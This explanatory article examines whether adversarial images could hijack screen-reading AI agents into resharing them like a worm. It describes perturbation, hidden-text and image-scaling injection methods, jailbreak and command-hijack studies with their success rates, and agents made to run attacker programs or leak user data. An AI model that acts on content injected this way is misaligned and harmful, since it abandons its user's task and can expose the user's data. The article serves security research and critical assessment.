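# Self-replicating adversarial images that make AI agents reshare them

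## How an image can give an AI agent orders, and what self-replication would require

A self-replicating adversarial image is a picture whose pixels have been altered slightly so that an AI agent that sees it on a screen shares it instead of doing its user's task. People notice nothing odd about the picture. Each share exposes more agents to it, and if enough of them share it in turn, it spreads like a computer worm. Researchers have built several parts of this process in laboratories, but it is still an open question whether the parts would work together on a real platform.

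The idea reached a wide audience in 2025 through *The New Frontier of AI Hacking*, a Scientific American article about a University of Oxford study. Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine learning professor and co-author of the study, gave the magazine an example. Someone posts an altered photo of Taylor Swift on Twitter. A user's agent comes across it while working, retweets it, and then does something harmful, such as sending out the user's passwords. When the next person views that user's feed with an agent running, their computer also retweets the photo and does the same harm. PetaPixel's *Seemingly Harmless Photos Could Be Used to Hack AI Agents* repeated the example for photographers. Both articles said that nobody had reported such an attack outside an experiment.

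In the experiments behind Gal's example, reported in *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), altered images made agents either exhaust the computer's memory or open a particular website. (The machine-learning conference NeurIPS lists the study under a later title, *MIP against Agent*.) The experiments did not test reposting. An early version of the paper raises the possibility that an image could make an agent engage with the post that carries it, but leaves this to future work. Gal's story therefore extrapolates from a mechanism that his group tested, and any of the steps it adds can fail.

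### From pixels to actions

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It receives a screenshot as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for the amounts of red, green and blue. In common designs, the model cuts this grid into small squares, and a component called a vision encoder turns each square into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Another layer converts these vectors into the format the model uses for tokens, the words and word fragments of ordinary text. The model then joins the image and text vectors into a single sequence and runs the same calculations on all of them to predict the next token.

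This design doesn't mark which vectors are instructions and which are content to look at. Developers train models to favour the user's request over whatever appears on a web page. This helps, but it produces only a tendency, which an attacker can try to overcome. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says of text that current language models enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt.

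*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this problem to one in the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Engineers fixed this by giving control signals their own channel. Database programmers have a similar remedy for SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Language models have no separate channel for commands. For that reason, an NCSC official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* warned that the weakness may never go away entirely and that defenders should concentrate on limiting the damage.

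In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that an agent reads, rather than in anything its user typed. Attackers already try this with text. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An altered image is another way to deliver the same kind of attack.

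An attack that makes a chatbot write something bad can make an agent do something bad, because an agent is a VLM in a loop with software that supplies screenshots and carries out the actions the model writes. Aichberger and colleagues describe this loop for agents that operate a desktop computer. The software takes a screenshot. A screen parser, a separate program, finds the buttons, text and pictures on it, draws numbered boxes around them and writes a description of each. In the Oxford tests, it found 62 such elements on one social media page. The VLM then receives the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, a record of earlier steps, the parser's descriptions and the screenshot with its boxes as a single sequence. It writes its reasoning about the screen, a plan, and the next action in a fixed format, such as a command to press the enter key. A last layer of software extracts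 the command and executes it, and the loop repeats with a new screenshot.

The user doesn't have to show the agent the malicious image, because the screenshot captures whatever is on the screen, including posts by strangers.

### Three ways to hide an instruction in a picture

An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an image's pixels that changes what a model does with the image. Write the original image as *x*, a long list of colour values, and the perturbation as *δ*, a list of changes of the same length. The model receives *x* + *δ*. The perturbation budget, *ε*, limits every single change:

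|*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every colour value *i*.

With a budget of 8 steps out of 255, no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range. The budget is an imperfect proxy for invisibility, since a change of that size is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), a study of agents that pass images to one another, tests attacks that spread their changes over the whole picture and "border" attacks, which change only a strip along the edge.

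Changes this small matter largely because there are so many of them. Suppose some part of a model computes a weighted sum of the colour values, with weights *wᵢ*. An attacker who moves every value by *ε*, each in the direction that raises the sum, raises it by *ε* × Σ|*wᵢ*|. That total grows with the number of pixels even though no value changes by more than *ε*, and a full-screen image at 1920 by 1080 pixels has more than six million colour values. A VLM is far more complicated than a weighted sum, but for small changes to the image it behaves enough like one for the same argument to apply.

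The attacker has to know which direction to push in, and can calculate it with white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal parameters. Attackers who have only black-box access often make the image for a model whose parameters they do have and hope it also works on the target. This is why Scientific American calls agents built on openly available models the most vulnerable.

The picture's pixels make one particular output very likely. In the Oxford attack, that output is the complete program that the agent's software then runs. Press accounts call this a hidden command, which is slightly misleading because the picture contains no message in any language.

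A cruder method is to write an actual message into the picture, as an ordinary sentence in tiny type or in a colour almost identical to the background. People tend to overlook it, but the model receives the exact colour values and may read the sentence if it can read writing in images. The same method works in documents. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, describes white text on a white background that Microsoft's Copilot assistant reads like any other text, because it discards colour and font size before processing.

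An attacker can also hide words that appear only when software shrinks the picture. AI systems often scale down large images before passing them to the model, and an attacker can arrange the pixels of the large version so that the small version shows an instruction. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* traces the idea to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig in Germany. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits used it to extract user data through several commercial products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool. SecurityWeek noted that in some of these products the victim never sees the shrunken picture the model receives.

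These differences affect how well an image can spread. A written sentence can in principle work on any model that can read it, while a perturbation is calculated for a particular model or set of models and may not work on others. The Oxford group's image largely failed against a VLM outside the set it was made for, even though that VLM came from the same family. However, a filter that extracts writing from images can detect faint text but not a perturbation. If the words appear only when the image is shrunk, a social media platform that resizes uploads might blur them away or make them visible to everybody.

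Some attacks on VLMs mislead the model without giving it any orders. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a perturbed photograph of the moon landing led a version of ChatGPT to tell its user that the picture was fake. The model answered the user's question wrongly, but it was not hijacked. In this field, a hijack means that an agent leaves its user's task to do what the attacker's content specifies. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used sequences of authentic, unaltered images with accurate-looking captions to steer models towards false claims. Both kinds of attack could help a rumour spread, but they don't make an agent share anything.

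### What a worm made of images would need

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads between devices on its own, according to The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*. In that interview, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot says worms used to rely on a fixed set of software flaws, so fixing those flaws stopped the worm on every updated device. WeWorm is a recent example of this older pattern. The security firm Calif developed it with the help of AI, and it spread through calls on the messaging service WeChat until WeChat's owner, Tencent, repaired the flaw, according to the OECD's *AI-Developed Worm Exploits WeChat Vulnerability, Threatens Over a Billion Accounts* (2026).

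The label "AI worm" covers different things. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to look for a way into each new machine, and it counts as having replicated once an independent copy is running there. An image worm would install nothing. It would spread as copies of a post, and an agent that reposts it may be working normally again a minute later. People can also spread it, since the picture looks ordinary and someone who likes it may repost it. Such a repost exposes agents as effectively as any other.

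Text worms are closer to self-replicating images. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes instructions that an agent writes into its own configuration file, executes when it restarts and then sends to other agents. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems* reports that the makers of Morris II, an early text worm, also put self-replicating prompts into image files, working in a controlled environment and without testing a public email assistant.

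For the worm in Gal's example to keep going on social media, all of the following must hold:

- an agent captures the post in a screenshot;
- the agent's model is one that the image works on;
- the image hijacks the agent in the middle of whatever it was doing;
- the agent completes the share;
- the file still works after re-encoding, the resizing and compression that a platform applies to an uploaded image;
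- another agent with a susceptible model sees the new post.

The chances multiply, so a low chance at any one step is enough to stop the spread. Aichberger and colleagues observe that if agents become as common as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of systems. This arithmetic about harm is right, provided that the image reaches all those users by some route other than resharing by agents, but it doesn't show that the image would spread by itself. An image spreads by itself only if each reshare causes more than one new reshare on average.

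Attack experiments provide little evidence about whether agents would see the post at all, because the experimenters usually make sure they do. In the Oxford social media tests, the altered image was always in the first post of the feed. Evidence about exposure has to come from how people use agents and from calculations about feeds. *VisualMontage* plausibly assumes that agents increasingly interpret social media content, but it does not try to measure how many do.

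Laboratory tests on single models help show how susceptible agents are to these images. The Oxford image carried over poorly to a model it was not made for, so *From Thinker to Society* (2026), an overview of agent security, overstates susceptibility when it describes such an image as a pathogen that takes over any agent that reads it.

Only tests on complete agents can show whether a hijack leads to a finished action. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in 600 cases across five models, using images made separately for each model. The model produced the attacker's target text in 84.5% of cases, the agent's software recognised the intended action in 47.0%, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%. The first figure is therefore about four times the attack's success rate. The attacks in that study ran terminal commands, so the rates for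 a share button could be higher or lower.

Scientific American reports that the hidden command survived resizing and compression. The resizing that Aichberger and colleagues include in their account of the agent happens on the user's own machine, when the software fits a screenshot to the model's input size. This is separate from the processing a platform applies to uploads, and tests of image compression as a defence are also relevant to that processing. How often an image is compressed also depends on how the agent shares it. A repost that points to the platform's stored copy may need no further compression, whereas an agent that saves the picture and uploads it again sends it through the platform's processing each time.

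The last step is infecting the next agent. The evidence for this step comes mainly from simulated populations, whose design can make it easy. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, 128 agents pass images around, all running the same model in any one experiment, and the paper acknowledges that this helps the attack spread. Text worms provide further evidence, with a similar limitation. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), agents pick up instructions from posts on a mock social network and can pass them on in their own posts, but the experimenters set the network's ranking so that the next agent was sure to see the infected post.

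## Laboratory tests on single models: steering a model with pixels, and transfer to other models

Most experiments with adversarial images have tested a single VLM, which receives a picture and a question and writes an answer. These tests measure how much an attacker can control a model's output with a change that people overlook, and whether an image made for one model works on another. Because no software carries out the model's answer, they can't establish that an agent would share a post.

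### Why changes too small to see add up

The weighted-sum argument becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose a model answers yes or no to a question about a picture according to this sum of its colour values, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

A positive score favours "yes" and a negative score favours "no". The picture is 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for vision encoders, and has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. If every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, moving a single value from its minimum to its maximum changes the score by only 0.001, a negligible amount.

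An attacker with a budget of 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.031 on this scale, moves every value by that amount in the direction that raises the score:

increase in *s* = *ε* × Σ|*wᵢ*| = (8/255) × 150.5 ≈ 4.7

With two possible answers, a language model would turn the score into a probability by the rule p(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If the original picture scored −2, the chance of "yes" would be 12%. The attack would raise the score to 2.7 and the chance to 94%. A budget of 4 steps would raise the chance to 59%, and a budget of 2 steps would raise it to only 31%.

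Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. If the attacker chose the direction of each change by tossing a coin, the score would typically move by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less than with calculated changes. So a model can handle grainy photographs well and still fail on a picture with much fainter, calculated changes.

In a real VLM the effect of one colour value depends on all the others, so an attacker with white-box access calculates how much the output would shift if each value changed slightly. This list of sensitivities, the gradient, plays the part of the weights. It is accurate only close to the current picture, so the attacker makes a small change, recalculates and repeats, always staying within the budget. In one formula, the aim is to

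minimise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *q*; *y*) over *δ*, subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every colour value *i*.

Here *q* is the text that accompanies the picture, *y* is the output the attacker wants, and *L* is the loss, usually −log p(*y* | *x* + *δ*, *q*). The loss is zero when the model is certain to write *y* and grows as *y* becomes less likely.

The choice of *y* largely determines how hard the problem is. A VLM writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model has a 95% chance of writing each of 20 tokens correctly, it gets the full text right only 36% of the time. At 99% per token, it succeeds 82% of the time. A command that software must execute therefore needs near certainty at every token. A gloomy tone is easier to produce because thousands of wordings can convey it.

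### Image hijacks

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied this method to LLaVA, an open VLM that combines the CLIP vision encoder with a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 language model. The study, which first circulated in 2023, tested attacks with four goals. The first was to make the model write a fixed sentence pointing the user to a malicious website, whatever the user had asked. The second was to make it write a command that emails the user's request to the attacker. The third was to jailbreak the model, making it comply with harmful requests that its safety training should make it refuse. The fourth was to make it answer questions as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

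The sentence had to match exactly. The email command had to be correct in every character of its template and contain the user's own words. The researchers checked the jailbreaks and the Eiffel Tower answers by hand. All tests used questions that had played no part in making the image. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Largest change per colour value | Fixed sentence | Email command | Jailbreak | Eiffel Tower in Rome |
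|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 of 255 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 of 255 | 94 | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| 8 of 255 | 99 | 73 | 92 | 5 |
| 16 of 255 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 10 |
| 32 of 255 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 40 |
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 64 | 85 |

The paper's summary gives a success rate of over 80% for every type of attack, but the Eiffel Tower attack reached that rate only when the attacker could change the picture without limit. With a limit of 8 steps, the false belief appeared in one answer out of twenty. When the image did work, the model did more than repeat a stock phrase. It named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

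In the jailbreak column, success unexpectedly fell when the attacker had more freedom. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the strongest images fitted their training target too closely, so the model wrote the agreeable opening the images were optimised to produce but never answered the request. This matters for hijacks generally because an image can meet its optimisation target without making the model do what the attacker wants.

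The email command is closest to what an agent would have to write to share something. But no email software was connected to the model, so a success here means only that the model wrote the correct text. In the agent tests by Liu, Sun and colleagues, correct text often led to no finished action.

Bailey and colleagues also tested a setting that resembles a social media feed, where the attacker controls only part of what the model sees. They confined the changes to a square patch but let the pixels inside it take any value. When the patch always sat in the same place, a square covering 7% of the picture produced the fixed sentence in 95% of cases but the email command in only 4%. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the picture to produce the sentence reliably, and at that size the email command never worked. A post in a feed moves as the user scrolls, which makes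 the attack harder, at least with a model of LLaVA's generation and a command that has to include the user's own words.

### Images that slant the answer

If an image forces a model to output a fixed sentence, a user who asks about a photo of a mountain may receive an advertisement for a website, and will notice that something is wrong. To avoid this, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, designed images that make the model answer the user's question about the picture, but with a slant the attacker has chosen. In their opening example, a user asks LLaVA about a chart of a company's share price, and the perturbation determines whether the answer is optimistic or pessimistic.

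In the formula, the target *y* is now a set of sensible answers, one for each of many questions, all with the desired slant. Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate these answers to 100 questions for each of 15 pictures, and kept 60% of the questions for testing. They attacked three open models (MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP) with twelve goals, including positive or negative sentiment, political bias, changing the language, spam, and inserting a web address. They used automatic classifiers and ChatGPT to check whether each answer met the goal.

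When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 255, the share of MiniGPT-4's answers that were positive rose from 18% to 44%. The share with a Republican slant rose from 0% to 45%, and the share with a Democratic slant rose from 0% to 38%. The model inserted the attacker's web address in 22% of its answers. ChatGPT rated about 96% of all answers to the altered images as relevant to the question and the image, compared with 0% for images made with an older jailbreaking method.

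The images had mixed results compared with written instructions, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as about as effective as telling the model outright to adopt the slant. On LLaVA, the share of negative answers rose only from 3% to 5% with the image, but reached 25% with a written instruction. On InstructBLIP, the image reduced the share of negative answers. Sometimes the image worked better than the instruction. LLaVA almost never switched to Spanish when asked to, but did so for 21% of questions when given an altered picture. The researchers' explanation is that LLaVA's later training on describing images had suppressed abilities its language model still had, and that the perturbation brought them back.

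These images could affect people as well as software. A user who gets a plausible answer with a political slant may believe it and repost the picture as a result. Zhang and colleagues imagine attackers planting such images in web pages and social media posts, but they ran no experiments with human readers. They also let pixel values change by up to 32 steps, four times the 8 used as an example earlier, and the effect is weaker with smaller changes. When the limit was cut to 16 steps, positive answers from MiniGPT-4 dropped from 44% to 26%.

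### More models, and questions the attacker cannot foresee

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, extended these results to more recent open models with a new attack. They tested it on versions of LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL. Their basic test combined ten pictures, ten target texts and five prompts, two of which were unsafe requests that a model ought to refuse. Success rates ranged from 78% to 100% across models and prompts. The published rates for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error.

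Wang, Wang and colleagues present this as the first demonstration that an imperceptible perturbation can control every token of a VLM's output. *Image Hijacks* had already made LLaVA output exact sentences with a budget of 4 steps. The 2025 study adds breadth by applying one method to several models and many kinds of harm. In its test of privacy breaches, none of the models revealed sensitive information about the people in unaltered pictures, but between 71% and 99% of the pictures altered with a budget of 4 steps made them do so.

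The study also tested hijacking, in which the user asks for one task, such as answering a question about the picture, and the image is meant to make the model do another, such as writing a caption. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether the switch had happened. These results need more careful reading because GPT-4o also detected a switch for between 24% and 81% of the unaltered pictures, since a good answer to a question about a picture can easily pass for a caption. For pictures altered with a budget of 4 steps, the range was 67% to 98%. For Phi-3, when the task was classification and the target was a caption, the rate rose from 81% to 98%, so the perturbation accounts for only about 16 percentage points. The results for LLaVA are more convincing. When the image was meant to replace an answer with a caption, the rate rose from 32% to 67%, and to 82% at 16 steps.

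A worm's author doesn't know what the user will have asked, a difficulty this kind of test leaves out. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much that matters. They made images meant to produce one of five fixed sentences, such as a polite refusal, and paired each image with the original question, rewordings of it, and unrelated questions. The answer had to match the target character for character. The budget was 16 steps.

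On InternVL-2.5, the 2025 attack succeeded in 94.4% of cases with the original question, but in only 3.5% with a reworded one and 0.1% with an unrelated one. The new attack achieved 97.8%, 97.1% and 95.7%. On the other three models (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL), the new attack succeeded with 79% to 89% of reworded questions and about two thirds of unrelated ones.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trace the difference to attention, the mechanism that sets how much a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. When an ordinary adversarial image survived a change of question, the model was drawing mainly on the image while it wrote its answer. When the image failed, the text of the new question had regained its influence. The new attack therefore also optimizes the image to dominate the model's attention. An experiment on InternVL-2.5 supports this account. Without that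 added objective, success with unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 14.0% for one target sentence.

Not every earlier attack depended on the wording of the question. Bailey and colleagues had reached 99% on unseen questions by calculating each image over a large collection of instructions, which the comparison attacks in the 2026 study didn't have. Both studies lead to the conclusion that an attacker who can inspect the model doesn't have to know the user's question in advance.

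This is less certain to carry over to an agent's much longer input. The questions and targets in the 2026 tests were short. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tried to make models output random sequences of 20 to 100 words, success declined as the sequences got longer, especially with unrelated questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues report the same difficulty with long outputs. A command to click a button can be short, but some agents write out their reasoning and a plan before they act, and it is harder to control all of that text with an image.

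### Does an image made for one model work on another?

Every success rate so far comes from the model that the attacker used to make the image. Agents on a real platform would run on many models, from several companies and in several versions. An image that works on only one model can spread only among the agents that use that model.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran the largest test of transfer among the studies discussed here. They used more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built themselves so that they could vary the vision encoder, language model, training data and safety training one at a time. They made jailbreak images, and Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful the VLMs' answers were. Each pixel could take any value, so the images didn't have to look natural.

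An image always worked on the model it was made for, and had little or no effect on any other. This was true whether or not the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had undergone safety training. Schaeffer and colleagues then made images that jailbroke eight models at once, in about as many steps as an attack on one model. These images failed on every model outside the group.

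The researchers found transfer only between very closely related models. In one test, the models started from identical parameters and differed only in that some had received additional training data. An image raised the harmfulness score on these models from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with roughly 87.5% on the model it was made for. Images made using a set of such models reached almost the maximum score on a similar model that the researchers had held back. The images never transferred to one related model, whose makers had used a different method to train the layer that connects the vision encoder to the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that this layer is critical to whether an image transfers.

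They also suggest why pictures might transfer worse than text. An attacker who adds 20 tokens of text to a prompt has at most about 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, while a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has something like 10^2,000,000. With so many possible pictures, the search may quickly find one that depends on quirks of the model being attacked, and adding more models to the group hardly narrows the choice. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why eight models were no harder to attack than one.

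The other studies mostly found the same. Bailey and colleagues made images for LLaVA and for BLIP-2, and neither set ever worked on the other model. An image they made for two models together worked in 99.8% of cases on one and 80.6% on the other, but never on BLIP-2. Wang, Wang and colleagues say that poor transfer across architectures limits their attack in real-world use. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested their images from InternVL-2.5 on three other models and report weak transfer, both for their own attack and for all the attacks they compared it with, but they give no figures.

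Zhang and colleagues, however, describe their slanted images as transferring well. Images they made on one version of MiniGPT-4 raised positive answers from 11% to 31% on InstructBLIP and from 13% to 47% on LLaVA. But they saved ten versions of each perturbation and reported whichever did best, which inflates the results. This selection may explain why the 47% exceeds the 41% they achieved with images made for LLaVA itself. On GPT-4o, the only commercial model they tried, positive answers fell from 28% to 23% and negative ones rose from 5% to 6%. Neutral answers rose from 67% to 83%, but this didn't require much steering because most of GPT-4o's answers were already neutral.

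Some attacks do seem to transfer to commercial models. The perturbed moon-landing photograph that fooled ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI doesn't publish the parameters needed to calculate the image on ChatGPT itself. Bailey and colleagues mention two earlier studies, both from 2023, whose images transferred to models the attackers couldn't inspect. One study targeted Google's chatbot Bard.

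All three attacks change how a model interprets the picture, which Bailey and colleagues distinguish from hiding an instruction in it. An attacker can make a model mistake a cat for a dog using only the vision encoder, by bringing its output close to what a picture of a dog would produce. Bailey and colleagues tried to bring the encoder's output close to the representation of a written instruction, but couldn't get close enough to affect the model's behaviour. They therefore made their hijacks by adjusting the image based on the text the complete model writes, which ties the image to that model.

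Much of the apparent disagreement about transfer comes from these different measures of success. A wrong description can be worded in many ways and still count, and any cheerful answer satisfies a sentiment classifier. A jailbreak counts if the output is harmful and useful, however the model phrases it. An exact sentence allows no deviation, and most commands to an agent's software allow very little. The strictest measure can miss partial progress. In the BLIP-2 experiment, the image never produced the target sentence, but the loss fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4, so the sentence had become more likely. If those figures are averages per token, as is usual, the model's typical chance of writing the next correct token had risen from under 1% to at most 5%. At 5% per token, the chance of completing a ten-token command is about one in ten trillion.

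Researchers disagree about whether jailbreak images transfer between models. Wang, Liu and colleagues credit a 2024 study by Niu and colleagues with images that transfer strongly between architectures. Schaeffer and colleagues treat that result only as a claim and point to important differences between the experiments. They largely failed to make transferable images despite serious efforts, but they don't claim that such images are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. Results with text also give some reason not to rule out transfer, since strings calculated on open models had already jailbroken GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, although later work questioned how general that result was.

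The tests also covered a narrow range of models. Nearly all were open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the systems behind today's leading agents. All the open ones attach a vision encoder to a language model, so the results may not hold for early-fusion models, which handle pictures and text as one kind of token from the start.

For now, an image worm would most plausibly spread among a large number of agents running the same open model or close variants of it. Even then, the attacker would have to keep up with model updates. Schaeffer and colleagues made an image to attack a model at an early point in its training, then tested it on later versions. Two more passes through the same training data, which were not meant to improve security, cut the harmfulness score from about 87.5% to 40%, not far above the 30% the model scored without any attack.

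## Tests on complete agents that read the screen

In a complete agent, an attacker's image has to affect the model's answer despite thousands of tokens of other input, and it has to work with the software that prepares the screenshot and carries out that answer. Tests on complete agents, or on large parts of them, show that an altered image can still work under these conditions when the attacker has a copy of the model. Researchers have used such images to make agents start programs, buy things and click in the wrong place, but none of the studies discussed here tested an image that makes an agent share it.

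### What the Oxford patches had to survive

*MIP against Agent*, the study behind the Taylor Swift example, calls its altered images malicious image patches because an attacker on a social network controls only one picture on the page. Aichberger and colleagues tested patches in the middle of a desktop wallpaper and as the picture in a post on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. They report that the patch covers about one seventh of the screen in both settings, but the pixel dimensions they give put the Bluesky picture at about 12%.

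The agent's own software limits what an attacker can do with that area. A screenshot stores colour values as whole numbers, so the calculated changes must be whole numbers too. The software then shrinks the screenshot, which measured 3,239 by 2,159 pixels in these tests, to fit the model's input. A pattern that works at full size may fail after shrinking, so the researchers approximated the resizing in their calculation.

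The screen parser caused a different problem, because an attacker can't use gradients to predict how it will react to a change in the pixels. If the parser drew a numbered box over the patch, the box would cover some of the altered pixels. If the patch led the parser to add a box or describe an element differently, the model would receive an input the attacker hadn't planned for. The researchers therefore chose pictures on which the parser drew no boxes, and checked during the calculation that this remained true. The check never failed, which they attributed to the changes being small.

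In the Bluesky setting, a "small" change meant up to 25 steps out of 255 for each colour value, about three times the 8-step budget in the earlier example. The wallpaper patch faded towards its corners, and its limit averaged about 3 steps. Aichberger and colleagues treated such changes as imperceptible, as is customary in the field, and don't report asking anyone whether the pictures looked odd.

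The tests ran in Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's test environment for agents that operate a Windows computer. The main agent used the 11-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open VLM from Meta, and a parser called OmniParser. The agent could run any Python program the model wrote, with ready-made commands for the mouse, keyboard and clipboard. For each setting, the researchers used 12 user requests and 12 screenshots to make the patches and kept another 12 of each for testing. The requests were ordinary tasks, such as setting a timer or changing the name on a browser profile.

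The attacker tried to make the model write either a 33-token program that filled the computer's memory or a 52-token program that opened a pornographic website. The agent's standing instructions tell the model to describe the screen and make a plan before it writes any code, but the target output contained only the program, so a successful patch made the model skip both steps. The shorter output reduces the difficulty with long outputs seen in the single-model tests, and the agent doesn't have to work out how to do what the attacker wants. Aichberger and colleagues found that when an image only steers an agent towards a goal, the agent often deviates from its task but fails to write a program that achieves the goal.

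The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the model's text output matched the attacker's program exactly. They did not score the state of the computer afterwards.

### New requests, new screens and another model

A setting called temperature determines how the software chooses each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a 99% chance still fails to appear once in a hundred draws. Success rates in the Bluesky setting, in percent, were:

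| Test | Memory program, temperature 0 | Memory program, temperature 1 | Website program, temperature 0 | Website program, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch made for one screen, new requests | 57 | 31 | 100 | 46 |
| Patch made for one screen, new screens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal patch, new requests and screens | 100 | 75 | 100 | 84 |
| Universal patch, new requests and screens, different parser | 62 | 29 | 98 | 71 |
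| Universal patch, new screens, in the middle of a task | 67 | 45 | 42 | 38 |

A patch made for one request on one screen worked every time on that combination, and fairly often when only the request changed. It never worked on a new screen. Since every user's feed shows different posts, such a patch would be of little use on a real platform.

The researchers then calculated universal patches over all 12 requests and 12 screens at once. This took about nine times as many optimisation steps in the Bluesky setting. At temperature 0, these patches worked on every unseen combination of request and screen. At temperature 1, they produced the memory program in 75% of cases and the website program in 84%.

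The single-model tests left open whether an image could still control the output when the model had much more text to read. These results show that it could, with 5,000 to 6,200 tokens of accompanying text. But the patch was "universal" only in the sense that it worked across different requests and surrounding posts, because it always stayed in the same place at the top of the feed. The tests don't show what happens when a user or an agent scrolls, and Bailey and colleagues had found that a patch that could appear anywhere needed to be much larger.

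Different agents may also use different parsers, which find different elements on the same screen and describe them in different words. When Aichberger and colleagues switched to a parser that had not been used to make the patches, the website patch still worked in 98% of cases at temperature 0, but the memory patch's success rate dropped to 62%. The rates for the wallpaper patches fell further, from 100% to 59% and 40%.

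An agent usually reaches a social media page after several steps, so its input includes a record of those steps. To test this, the researchers started an agent on an empty desktop and asked it to summarise the latest content on Bluesky. Once it had opened a browser and found the site, they placed a patch on each of their prepared screenshots and checked what the model wrote. On unseen screens, success rates were between 38% and 67%, compared with 75% to 100% at the start of a task.

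The record of earlier steps is probably the main reason for this drop. On the screens used to make it, the website patch worked every time with new requests at the start of a task, but in only 61% of mid-task cases at temperature 0. Aichberger and colleagues conclude that the patches succeed regardless of when the agent encounters them, which overstates the results. The figures at temperature 1 may also be based on very little data, because at that setting the agent reached the site in only one run out of five.

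Changing the model had the largest effect. The researchers calculated one wallpaper patch for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision together, and it produced the memory program at least 91% of the time on each of them. It never worked on a fourth version at any temperature, even though one of the three had the same number of parameters as the fourth and another had the same kind of training. The patch slightly raised the probability of the attacker's program on the fourth version, but far too little to make the model write it.

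### The claim of a first worm

In their closing discussion, Aichberger and colleagues go beyond their experiments and describe how a hijacked agent could post or share patches on social media, where other agents would capture and redistribute them. They write that their findings reveal the potential for this mechanism, and call it, to the best of their knowledge, the "first demonstration of an OS agent computer worm" (OS stands for operating system). They leave exploring it systematically to future work.

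The experiments did not demonstrate a worm, which would have to spread from one victim to at least one other. Neither of the two programs posted, shared or copied a picture, and no hijacked agent passed anything to another agent.

The researchers assume that if patches can reliably trigger two such different programs, they can trigger anything else the agent can do. This is reasonable for programs of the same kind, because the method treats the program as a string of tokens to reproduce. But both tested programs were fixed sequences of commands that didn't depend on the content of the page. Sharing a post normally requires clicking a button beside it, and that button moves on the screen as the feed scrolls. Many platforms then require a second click on a menu, which the agent sees only in its next screenshot. The Oxford results don't show that an image can control actions like these.

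The experiments also don't show that a patch would survive being posted. The researchers inserted their patches into screenshots of a Bluesky page and don't report, in the paper or its appendix, uploading them to Bluesky or any other live service. The patches therefore never went through a platform's re-encoding.

The study does provide strong evidence for an earlier stage of Gal's story. A single picture in a feed can make a complete agent's model write an executable program of the attacker's choice, even though the attacker doesn't know the user's request or the other posts on the screen.

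### Attacks judged by what the browser does

Making an agent click an item the attacker has chosen is closer to what sharing would require. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on agents that shop and make bookings in a web browser. Its attack, WebMirage, alters one picture on the page, such as a product photo, so that the agent selects the attacker's item instead of the one it would otherwise have chosen.

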